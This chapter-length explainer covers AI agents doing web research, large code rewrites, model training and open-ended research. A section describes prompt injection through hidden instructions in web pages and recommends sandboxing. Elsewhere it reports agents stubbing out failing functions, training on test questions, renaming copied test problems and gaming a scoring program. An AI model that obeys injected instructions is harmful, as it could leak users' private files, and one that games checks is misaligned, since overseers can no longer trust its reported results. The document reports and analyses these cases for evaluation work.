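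Several agents can help with a broad search. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp working alone and 93.3% as a team of agents, and that Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. In the flood-warning search, ten agents could each take one country. They would have been less useful in the first rounds of the hydrologist's search, when nobody yet knew the word "dewatered", but later each could have read one candidate paper.

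A fixed collection is often better than the open web when the user knows where the evidence should be. Xiong and colleagues tested four models on the same questions with both kinds of search. On the single-paper questions, the models averaged 5.4% with a collection of papers and 4.0% with the web, where abstracts and summaries often omit the decisive details. The open web is needed for recent events and for subjects that no collection covers.

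The user can also give a stopping rule. The hydrologist might ask the agent to continue until every condition has a source and two further searches have found no new candidate, with a limit on cost in case that never happens. For the report, it is useful to ask for:

- the link and a short quotation beside each important claim, so that a reader can find the passage
- the date of each source and the date to which its information applies
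- disagreements between sources, with the reason for preferring one
- the searches that found nothing

A quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase, but it can still leave out a condition that appears in the source's next sentence. [The general methods for checking such work](#) matter more as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent that reads the open web is exposed to prompt injection attacks, in which someone places instructions in a page, email or file in the hope that a model will follow them. A person looking at the page may not see these instructions. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat page contents as information rather than instructions, but no part of the network enforces the distinction.

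The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only search and write a report, the attacker might get it to recommend a product or ignore a critical source. If it can also read private files and send messages, the attacker might get it to disclose those files. In either case the report can look normal, so reading it carefully may not reveal the attack.

Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, the risk adds up as an agent reads more pages and an attacker keeps trying different versions.

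The safest arrangement is to keep the agent that reads unknown pages away from anything valuable. The hydrologist could run the web search in a sandbox without access to email or unpublished data, then give the finished report to a second agent that has the private files but can't send anything out. The report might still carry a false claim or a hidden instruction, but the second agent couldn't follow an instruction to send the files to an attacker.

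## Having an agent write and run code

Coding agents rely heavily on error messages, which may appear within seconds of running a wrong line of code. A false sentence in a report gives no such signal until somebody checks it or acts on it. Some of the largest jobs people have given agents are also in software, including two rewrites in 2026 that each produced about 800,000 lines of new code.

### The coding cycle

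Suppose the hydrologist maintains a small program that other researchers use to average river temperatures, and one of them reports that its July figure is slightly too low. The program's files are in a repository, a folder whose history Git records. The repository includes a test suite, which runs parts of the program and compares the results with expected ones. An agent might fix the fault like this:

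1. **Read the repository.** The agent searches for the function that computes monthly averages, then opens that file, its tests and any instructions for contributors.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** It writes a test with 30 days at 10.0 degrees and a 31st at 13.1. The average should be 10.1, but the program returns 10.0, so it is probably leaving out the last day.
3. **Edit the code.** It finds a comparison that keeps only the days before the end of the month, and changes it to include the last day.
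4. **Run the tests.** The new test passes but an old one fails, because a second function now counts 29 readings for February 2026 instead of 28.
5. **Read the error and repeat.** The message leads to the second function, where somebody once added the missing day by hand. The agent removes that workaround, and every test passes.
6. **Submit.** The agent sends the change as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainer can merge into the main version, send back or reject.

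An agent can easily skip step 2, but a test that fails before the change and passes after it is the best evidence that the change fixed the fault. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes the same cycle on a running application. Codex, the company's coding agent, searches the logs, changes the code, restarts the application and tries it again. Single Codex runs regularly last more than six hours.

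The error in step 4 came from running the program, so it did not depend on the model's assessment of its own work. It also identified the faulty function and took almost no time or computation to obtain, so an agent can repeat the cycle hundreds of times. A paragraph of prose can't be run to check whether it is true. A second model can criticise it, but may make the same mistake as the first. Tests only find faults in the behaviour they cover, so a program can mishandle readings in Fahrenheit and still pass if no test includes them.

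### Code as a product and code as a calculation

In this example the code is the product. Other people will run it for years and have to change it, so it should be readable and fit the rest of the program. Agents also write code to find something out, such as the July averages for twelve stations. The hydrologist wants those numbers and may never run the script again, so clumsy code does little harm if the answer is right.

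But a script can run without an error and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the sensor at station 9 fails every night, when the water is cooler. A script that averages the remaining readings will give a figure that is too high. The hydrologist can ask the agent how many readings it used from each station and what it did about missing ones, then recompute one station separately. The script is still worth keeping, because it records exactly how the agent got its numbers.

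### Two very large rewrites

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to say when to release each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. (A compiler translates source code into a form that the computer can execute.)

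Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude agents to rewrite its Zig code in Rust in 11 days in May. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

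Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table for other agents to use. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers had their own context windows and did not see the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

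None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then worked on the test suite, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May every test passed on all six versions of Windows, macOS and Linux that Bun supports. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made about 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, tried some commands by hand and merged the new code.

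The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, reading their output and correcting their instructions. Early on, agents that shared a folder ran Git commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the process instead of repairing the code by hand. The reviewing agents now had to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped within a few hours.

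The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. Afterwards the team completed 11 rounds of security review, and in early July ordinary users could still get the Rust version only as a test release. The Rust version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster in the team's tests. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults in things that had worked before, which the team has since repaired.

GitHub rewrote the harness behind Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, one piece at a time, moving it from TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, to Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, drove most of the work. By his accounting, it cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of his own time, while a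 team without agents would have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, adds that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, supported by automated tests and human review. Each pull request replaced one component, and GitHub published 135 releases along the way. GitHub advertised the migration as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the software that connects it to other programming languages. The three weeks therefore understate the human effort.

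The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite by hand can grow from an estimated nine months to more than two years because developers keep adding features to the old program, which the new one then has to copy. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the old version had little time to change. GitHub avoided the problem by putting each new component into use as soon as it was ready.

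### Checking new code against old

A rewrite of an existing program is unusually easy to check, because a test can give the old and new versions the same input and compare their outputs. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to move parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required the output to match byte for byte. The work produced 25,000 lines in two weeks, with no regressions. The developer chose what to move and in what order, using hundreds of small prompts. In a larger example from Anthropic, Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, ending with a check that the two versions matched.

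Another advantage was that Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents might have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden the same mistake in the program.

Even 1.4 million comparisons missed some faults. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig ran that statement in every version of the program. The agents translated it into an almost identical Rust assertion, but the Rust compiler removes such assertions from the version that users receive. Everything worked in the developers' version, but the file was never added to the list in the users' version.

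Elsewhere, an agent left in a temporary value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and then hit a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the new program with the old one cannot reveal errors like this, because both programs contain them.

New features are harder to check because there is no earlier version to compare them with. People may also disagree about how a new screen should look, or find out what they want only after trying it. The Bun and GitHub rewrites are strong evidence that agents can produce and repair a huge amount of code when they have a good reference, but much weaker evidence that agents could design a new program of the same size.

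### Setting up a coding task

For most other tasks, somebody has to write down what the program should do. A bug report may be enough for a small repair. For larger changes, a list of features can leave out behaviour that users depend on. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving the blogging software DasBlog to a newer framework, a project that began in 2017 and did not use agents. Old web addresses and users' passwords, settings and news feeds all had to keep working. An agent can find such requirements only in the request, the code or the tests.

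It also matters who writes the tests. If the agent in the first example had written both the code and a test on the assumption that July has 30 days, the test would have passed. The hydrologist could guard against this by supplying a few results worked out by hand. A second agent could also write tests from the description without seeing the code, although it might misread an ambiguous description in the same way. Whoever writes the tests, the coding agent shouldn't be able to change them unnoticed, because weakening a test is an easy form of reward hacking.

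The right size for a change depends mostly on how much somebody can review. GitHub's method of replacing one component at a time lets a reviewer read each change separately, and one component is easier to undo than a whole new program. Sumner preferred to move Bun all at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. That choice makes sense only with a very good test suite. Most projects don't have one, so smaller changes are safer for them.

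A plan is most useful when an early decision will affect many files. If Sumner's translation guide had contained a mistake, agents could have repeated it in more than a thousand places, so the guide was worth several hours of work and a trial on three files. For a fix of a few lines, reading the finished change is usually quicker than discussing a plan. The agent also needs some guidance about the repository. OpenAI found that one large instruction file worked badly, and recommends a short guide that shows the agent where to find things.

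### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, in August 2024. For each task, the agent gets an issue report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade its solution. These tests come from the change that the project's developers made. A solution succeeds if it passes the new tests and does not break the old ones.

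The benchmark became a standard measure for new models, but the repairs were public, so models could learn them during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

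OpenAI then withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents examined these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tests rejected good solutions because they required details missing from the task description. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers identified this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

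The 80.3% score is therefore hard to interpret. It means the model passed 587 tasks, but if 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound. At least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, must then have come from broken tasks. A model can solve a broken task properly, but passing the task's tests is poor evidence that it did.

No single benchmark has replaced these two. GitHub compares harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and METR now measures time horizons on longer tasks. The strongest models have little room left to improve on the older tests, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved most of even the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in Liu and Han's experiments.

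### Changes that maintainers would reject

A project's maintainers can find a fix unacceptable even if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which changes were written by AI.

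Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose work was accepted on 34% of the tasks scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected or sent back about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests.

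Some of these changes did not fix the reported fault, or they broke something else. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Such code can cause trouble later. Suppose the hydrologist's program already has a function that reads dates in two formats, but an agent writes a second one without finding the first. Every test passes, but when a third format comes into use, somebody updates only one of the functions. The program then accepts dates in the new format in one place and rejects them in another.

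METR's study does not prove that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on Claude Opus 4, mainly in code quality. For now, a user should still review a change before merging it, even if it passes the tests.

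Review gets much harder as changes grow. The human repairs in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while the Bun rewrite added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read them all. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the old, but also relied on checking that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes. According to Jovanović, no human read all of GitHub's 800,000 lines either. Both teams had extensive tests, and a team without them would be merging code that nobody had checked.

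### Trials of developer speed

Writing code faster does not necessarily save time, because developers also have to explain the task, wait, review the result and repair it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. This surprised METR, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers' reviews make the slowdown a little less surprising, since many of those solutions would have needed more work.

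That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, according to data published in February, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Suppose AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

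Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. Suppose two repairs would take 40 minutes each by hand, and a developer instead supervises two agents that work at the same time and take an hour each. Each repair appears to take 50% longer, but the developer finishes both in 60 minutes instead of 80. METR is redesigning its trials and has started to estimate time savings from records of coding agents' work.

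## Having an agent build and train models

A coding agent usually finds out within seconds or minutes whether a change works, but an agent that trains models may wait hours for a single score. Repeating the experiment will give a slightly different score. Programs automated a narrow part of this work long before agents could attempt the rest.

### Automated machine learning before agents

Training adjusts a network's parameters, but somebody first has to choose its hyperparameters. These include the number of layers and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program chooses them. A person lists the hyperparameters and a range for each, and the program trains models with different combinations and returns the best.

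*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods, which differ in how they pick the next combination of settings to try. Random search picks without using earlier results. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which combinations will score well. An evolution strategy samples new combinations near the best earlier ones. The combinations can include design choices such as the network's depth and width, so these methods can search over model designs as well as training settings.

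An automated hyperparameter search cannot go beyond the limits that a person set. Suppose a hydrologist wants a model that predicts tomorrow's water temperature at each station, but some of one station's readings are in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. A search over learning rates will only find the rate that works best on the faulty data. An agent can open the data, notice the units and rewrite the code that prepares the readings. It can also change the training program and study the model's errors before choosing the next experiment.

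### The training loop

The agent repeats four steps until its time or money runs out:

1. It proposes a recipe, meaning the data, the training method, the hyperparameters and the model to start from.
2. It runs the recipe, which produces a new model.
3. It scores that model on examples kept out of training, called the validation set.
4. It keeps the new version if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

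In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) reduced this loop to three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training code, all of which the agent may edit. The third holds the agent's instructions, which a person edits. Each run trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor, so an agent can try about a hundred changes overnight.

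The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Better predictions take fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Every run lasts five minutes, which makes a large, slow model comparable with a small, fast one, but the winning model may suit only runs of that length on that kind of processor.

Ferreira and colleagues used this set-up to compare agents with the older search programs. Every method had 24 hours, started from a score of about 0.991, and ran three times. A form of Bayesian optimisation that could change only 14 hyperparameters lowered the score to 0.9768 on average. An agent that could rewrite the training code lowered it to 0.9814 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude agent and Bayesian optimisation were effectively tied, because scores from repeated runs of either method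 differed by about ten times the gap between the two.

Language models did much worse when they too could change only the 14 hyperparameters. One barely moved from its starting point. Two others chose models too large for the processor's memory in 48% and 61% of their runs, about as often as random search did. The best result, 0.9739, came when an evolution strategy proposed every recipe and Opus 4.6 could revise 30% of them. Newer models may do better alone, but if a job consists only of tuning a short list of numbers, an ordinary search program takes little compute and is hard to outperform.

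### How repeated selection inflates the best score

Suppose an agent runs this loop, and the results of identical code vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. The last column of the table gives the average over many runs, which the agent does not have.

| Round | Change | Measured score | Decision | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.991 | Starting point | 0.991 |
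| 1 | Higher learning rate | 0.986 | Keep | 0.987 |
| 2 | Twice as many layers | None (out of memory) | Discard | None |
| 3 | New random seed | 0.983 | Keep | 0.987 |
| 4 | Larger batches of text | 0.985 | Discard | 0.985 |

The agent would report an improvement of 0.008, but the real one is 0.004. A random seed fixes the chance choices in training but doesn't remove their effect on the score, so the agent kept a lucky result in round 3. In round 4 it discarded a real improvement because a score of 0.985 did not beat the lucky 0.983 (lower is better).

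The error grows with the number of attempts. If none of K changes has any effect and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the best measured score will be better than the true one by about 1.03 standard deviations when K is 4, 1.77 when K is 16 and 2.5 when K is 100. In this example, a hundred useless changes tried overnight would appear to improve the model by 0.005.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. These loops don't train a model, but the keep-or-discard step is the same. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements. When a loop judged every version on the same 16 questions, its final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.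 Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the results of whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

Reporting only the best result from several random seeds is enough to produce a false gain. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect across 2,047 datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The effect nearly disappeared in datasets with 5,000 examples, because larger test sets give less noisy scores.

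Reusing a validation set does not always do this much harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which improvements on old benchmarks largely carried over to new test sets despite years of reuse. The researchers produced severe overfitting in Claude agents by giving them the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

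### From Kaggle competitions to post-training

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, the best agent, which used o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025, an agent with a more elaborate harness had done well enough for a medal in up to 47%. Most Kaggle tasks require a model that makes one kind of prediction, such as whether a customer will leave.

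Rank and colleagues gave agents a task closer to the work of an AI company. Each agent received a base language model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It had to find its own training data and write all its own code. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool calls, creative writing and health advice.

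In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Six months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 9.9%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Base models often lose marks by answering in the wrong format, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised their score to 18.1% without further training. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models how to present an answer.

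The agents did better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B solely to write tool calls, and the resulting model wrote them correctly 89% of the time. Google's own post-trained version, which Google had trained for many purposes, scored 67%. The same agent also broke this benchmark's rules in runs with three of the four base models by training on the test questions, which the hosting site files under "train". A language model checked each run for cheating, and a flagged run received the untrained model's score, so the reliability of the 89% depends on that check.

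Later audits flagged 23 runs by five other agents. Twelve of these were by Opus 4.6, which had the best average and made 84 runs in total. In one of the 12, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions.

### The Athanor campaign

In October 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues reported a much larger attempt in *Athanor*. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B-Base, that had learned only to predict text. The agents had to turn it into one model good at six things: mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and acting over several steps in the text game AlfWorld. The agents worked for 104 hours, each with eight graphics processors.

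People gave the agents a one-sentence goal, a budget, 447 public datasets, and starter code for fine-tuning, GRPO and other standard methods. A program had already removed dataset rows that overlapped the tests. Software outside the agents' sandboxes ran the training jobs, scored the models and recorded every result. An operator replaced failed machines and sent a few factual messages, but nobody gave research advice.

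The agents chose the data, wrote the programs that prepared it, changed the training algorithms and set the hyperparameters. They also decided which model to start each experiment from, when to request a score and what to submit. They could not use another model as a teacher. They could see their scores and marked answers on a development suite of six tests, but did not know about a second suite with different questions on the same six abilities.

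Zhou and colleagues settled on one way to measure the result before the campaign. Afterwards they added a second that allowed longer answers, because models that reason at length often ran out of tokens under the original limits. The table compares the agents' model with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

| Test suite and measurement | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's version |
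|---|---|---|---|
| Development, as planned | 16.1 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Held-out, as planned | 8.7 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| Development, added later | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Held-out, added later | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The paper's headline figures come from the later measurement, where the agents' model was slightly ahead of Alibaba's version, rather than the planned one, where it was slightly behind. Both gaps on the held-out suite could be due to chance, so the agents matched Alibaba's version on average but did not clearly beat it.

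The gap between the two models varied widely by task. In the planned held-out measurement, the agents' model scored 78.8 on AlfWorld, compared with 65.9 for Alibaba's version, but only 63.7 on logic puzzles, compared with 81.0. Without AlfWorld, the agents' model would have been 4.2 points behind on average. Alibaba's separate reasoning version of the same model scored 63.0 on the held-out suite in the later measurement, well ahead of both.

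The campaign cost about $11,800. About $10,800 went to graphics processors and only $1,074 to the agents, because their sessions spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs. The best score reached 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

This is a far better result than any in PostTrainBench, but the agents also had a newer model, starter code and about 300 times as much processor time for a single trained model. Stronger models had also written much of the public training data, so the agents did not start entirely from scratch. Zhou and colleagues ran one campaign with one base model, so it is unclear how often another team would do as well.

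### How the four agents worked

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the campaign's records that the recipe was a new combination of known methods. The agents fine-tuned the base model on written solutions, which brought the best score to 49.7, and then used reinforcement learning to raise it to 61.7. Next they merged models by averaging their parameters and pushed the result further away from the base model, bringing the score to 65.5. Finally, they had the merged model answer each training problem four times and trained it on its shortest correct answers, which raised the score to 66.1.

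The most inventive step fixed a fault in the reinforcement learning. On most of the tests, the model always had to write its most probable next token, which often made it get stuck repeating itself. GRPO had little effect because it trained on answers with randomly sampled tokens, which rarely got stuck. Agent 3 noticed this by reading the failed answers, and changed the program so that a quarter of the training answers followed the same rule as the tests. Repetitive answers now received no reward, and training made them less likely. On a small validation set, the number of stuck answers fell from 86 to 18, and the next full score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

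The other three agents were using this change within six hours. For the first 15.8 hours, though, the agents had read one another's files but exchanged no models. Then the operator mentioned that only the team's best submission would count, and 56 seconds later an agent fetched another agent's model. From hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents.

They also settled on similar ideas very early. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training sets. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. Agent 3 later trained a model on different data to add variety, but dropped the model because it scored near 55 when the team's best was near 62. By the fourth day, the agents were all refining variants of one model, and progress had almost stopped.

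The agents caught some problems with their data but rarely checked whether the training answers were correct. They found answers that were too long or that the scoring program could not read, and repaired a program that had marked every logic puzzle as a duplicate. One agent noted that some training answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. This weakness is natural when scores guide the work, because a few wrong answers may lower a score slightly without causing an error message.

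### Finding a training method

The same loop can look for a training method instead of a single good model. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels the examples from which a stronger one learns. AI safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher's faulty labels would suggest. The score is the performance gap recovered:

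PGR = (score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the teacher's, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

In the 2026 project *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for judging which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

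That score is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked to the scoring program. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed a single prediction and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

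Tests on new problems are therefore better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried a third highly ranked method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production software, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents had found at least one idea that worked elsewhere, but their ranking of ideas did not reliably predict which ones would.

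As in Athanor, agents with no instructions about where to start soon settled on the same few approaches. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Detailed ideas written in advance worked much worse, because many sounded sensible but failed. In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Existing public benchmarks for these behaviours gave the agents scores to improve. The strongest methods reduced the behaviours significantly.

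### Whether experience carries over

A person who has built one forecasting model usually builds the next one faster. Qin, Deng and colleagues tested whether agents do too in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026). They gave five agents series of related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, and allowed 30 minutes for each task. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks, while in the other it started each task from scratch.

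All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led agents that started without it by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Keeping experience seems to save an agent the time needed to produce a first working solution, without reliably improving the final one. It would be most valuable when each experiment takes a lot of time or compute, or when the deadline is short. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so the differences between individual agents are uncertain.

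### Setting up a training task

The loop needs a score that the user trusts. The hydrologist could use the average error of the temperature forecasts, but the choice of test days matters. If the program picks them at random, the model may be trained on Monday and Wednesday and tested on Tuesday, when the water was almost the same temperature. Training on data through 2024 and validating on 2025 is safer.

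An average can also favour the wrong model. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that once a model is good, differences in its overall score are often no larger than the noise, while differences between groups of cases may be decisive. A forecast that improves slightly at eleven stations could get much worse at the twelfth during heatwaves, when fish are most at risk, so the hydrologist should ask for separate scores by station and season. In much open-ended research, nobody can define a reliable score for the loop to improve.

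Next, the hydrologist could set up a sealed test by keeping the 2026 readings on another computer and scoring only the final model on them. If the agent receives that score and tries again, the 2026 readings become a second validation set. It can also help to tell the agent about the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents built a program in each of twelve unattended runs to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. They stopped memorising the visible examples once their instructions included a paragraph disclosing the held-out test. The best program took an hour to produce and did about ten times better on held-out recordings than the existing program, which people had worked on for months.

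Experiments also need software that runs them reliably and records which data and code produced each model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made tools and fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. On PostTrainBench, these raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 12.1 to 19.6 and GPT-5.4's from 23.2 to 26.9. GPT-5.4's gain is less certain, because its score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs in Rank and colleagues' tests.

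Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that approvals and prescribed steps held stronger agents back, and Wen and colleagues found the same with a fixed research procedure. Both teams still provided software for routine work such as running jobs and scoring models. A user with a strong agent should probably provide such software too, but let the agent decide the order of experiments. A weaker agent may also need a fixed procedure.

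The last requirement is a budget with a stopping rule. Some agents in PostTrainBench stopped after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Athanor's agents, by contrast, could have kept merging similar models indefinitely. The operator ended that campaign 40 hours before the extended deadline because the best score had risen by less than one point in a day. A user can set a similar rule in advance, but should also reserve enough money to rerun the best few models with new random seeds. When Athanor's agents retested 23 of their best models, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

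## Having an agent do open-ended research

An agent that trains models gets a score for every change it tries. Much research has no such score, so somebody has to choose a question worth answering, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when an approach has failed. Mathematics is easier in this respect, because a proof checker can confirm an AI's proof even if nobody knew where to look for one.

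Suppose the hydrologist wants to know why some stretches of the river stay cooler in summer. An agent suggests that shade from trees is the cause, compares six shaded stations with the other six and finds no significant difference. It could report that shade doesn't matter, but six stations per group may be too few to detect an effect. If shade cools the water by half a degree and other causes make stations differ with a standard deviation of one degree, this comparison would miss the effect more than 80% of the time. The hydrologist would need about 63 stations in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

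The agent's code has no bug, so no error message appears. A good researcher would see that this comparison could not have answered the question and think of a better comparison, such as one station's temperatures before and after a landowner cut down the trees beside it.

### Two shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the findings. The paper's own authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

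The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN's accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a fall without using the right answers for the new data, and that doesn't go off when changes in the data are harmless.

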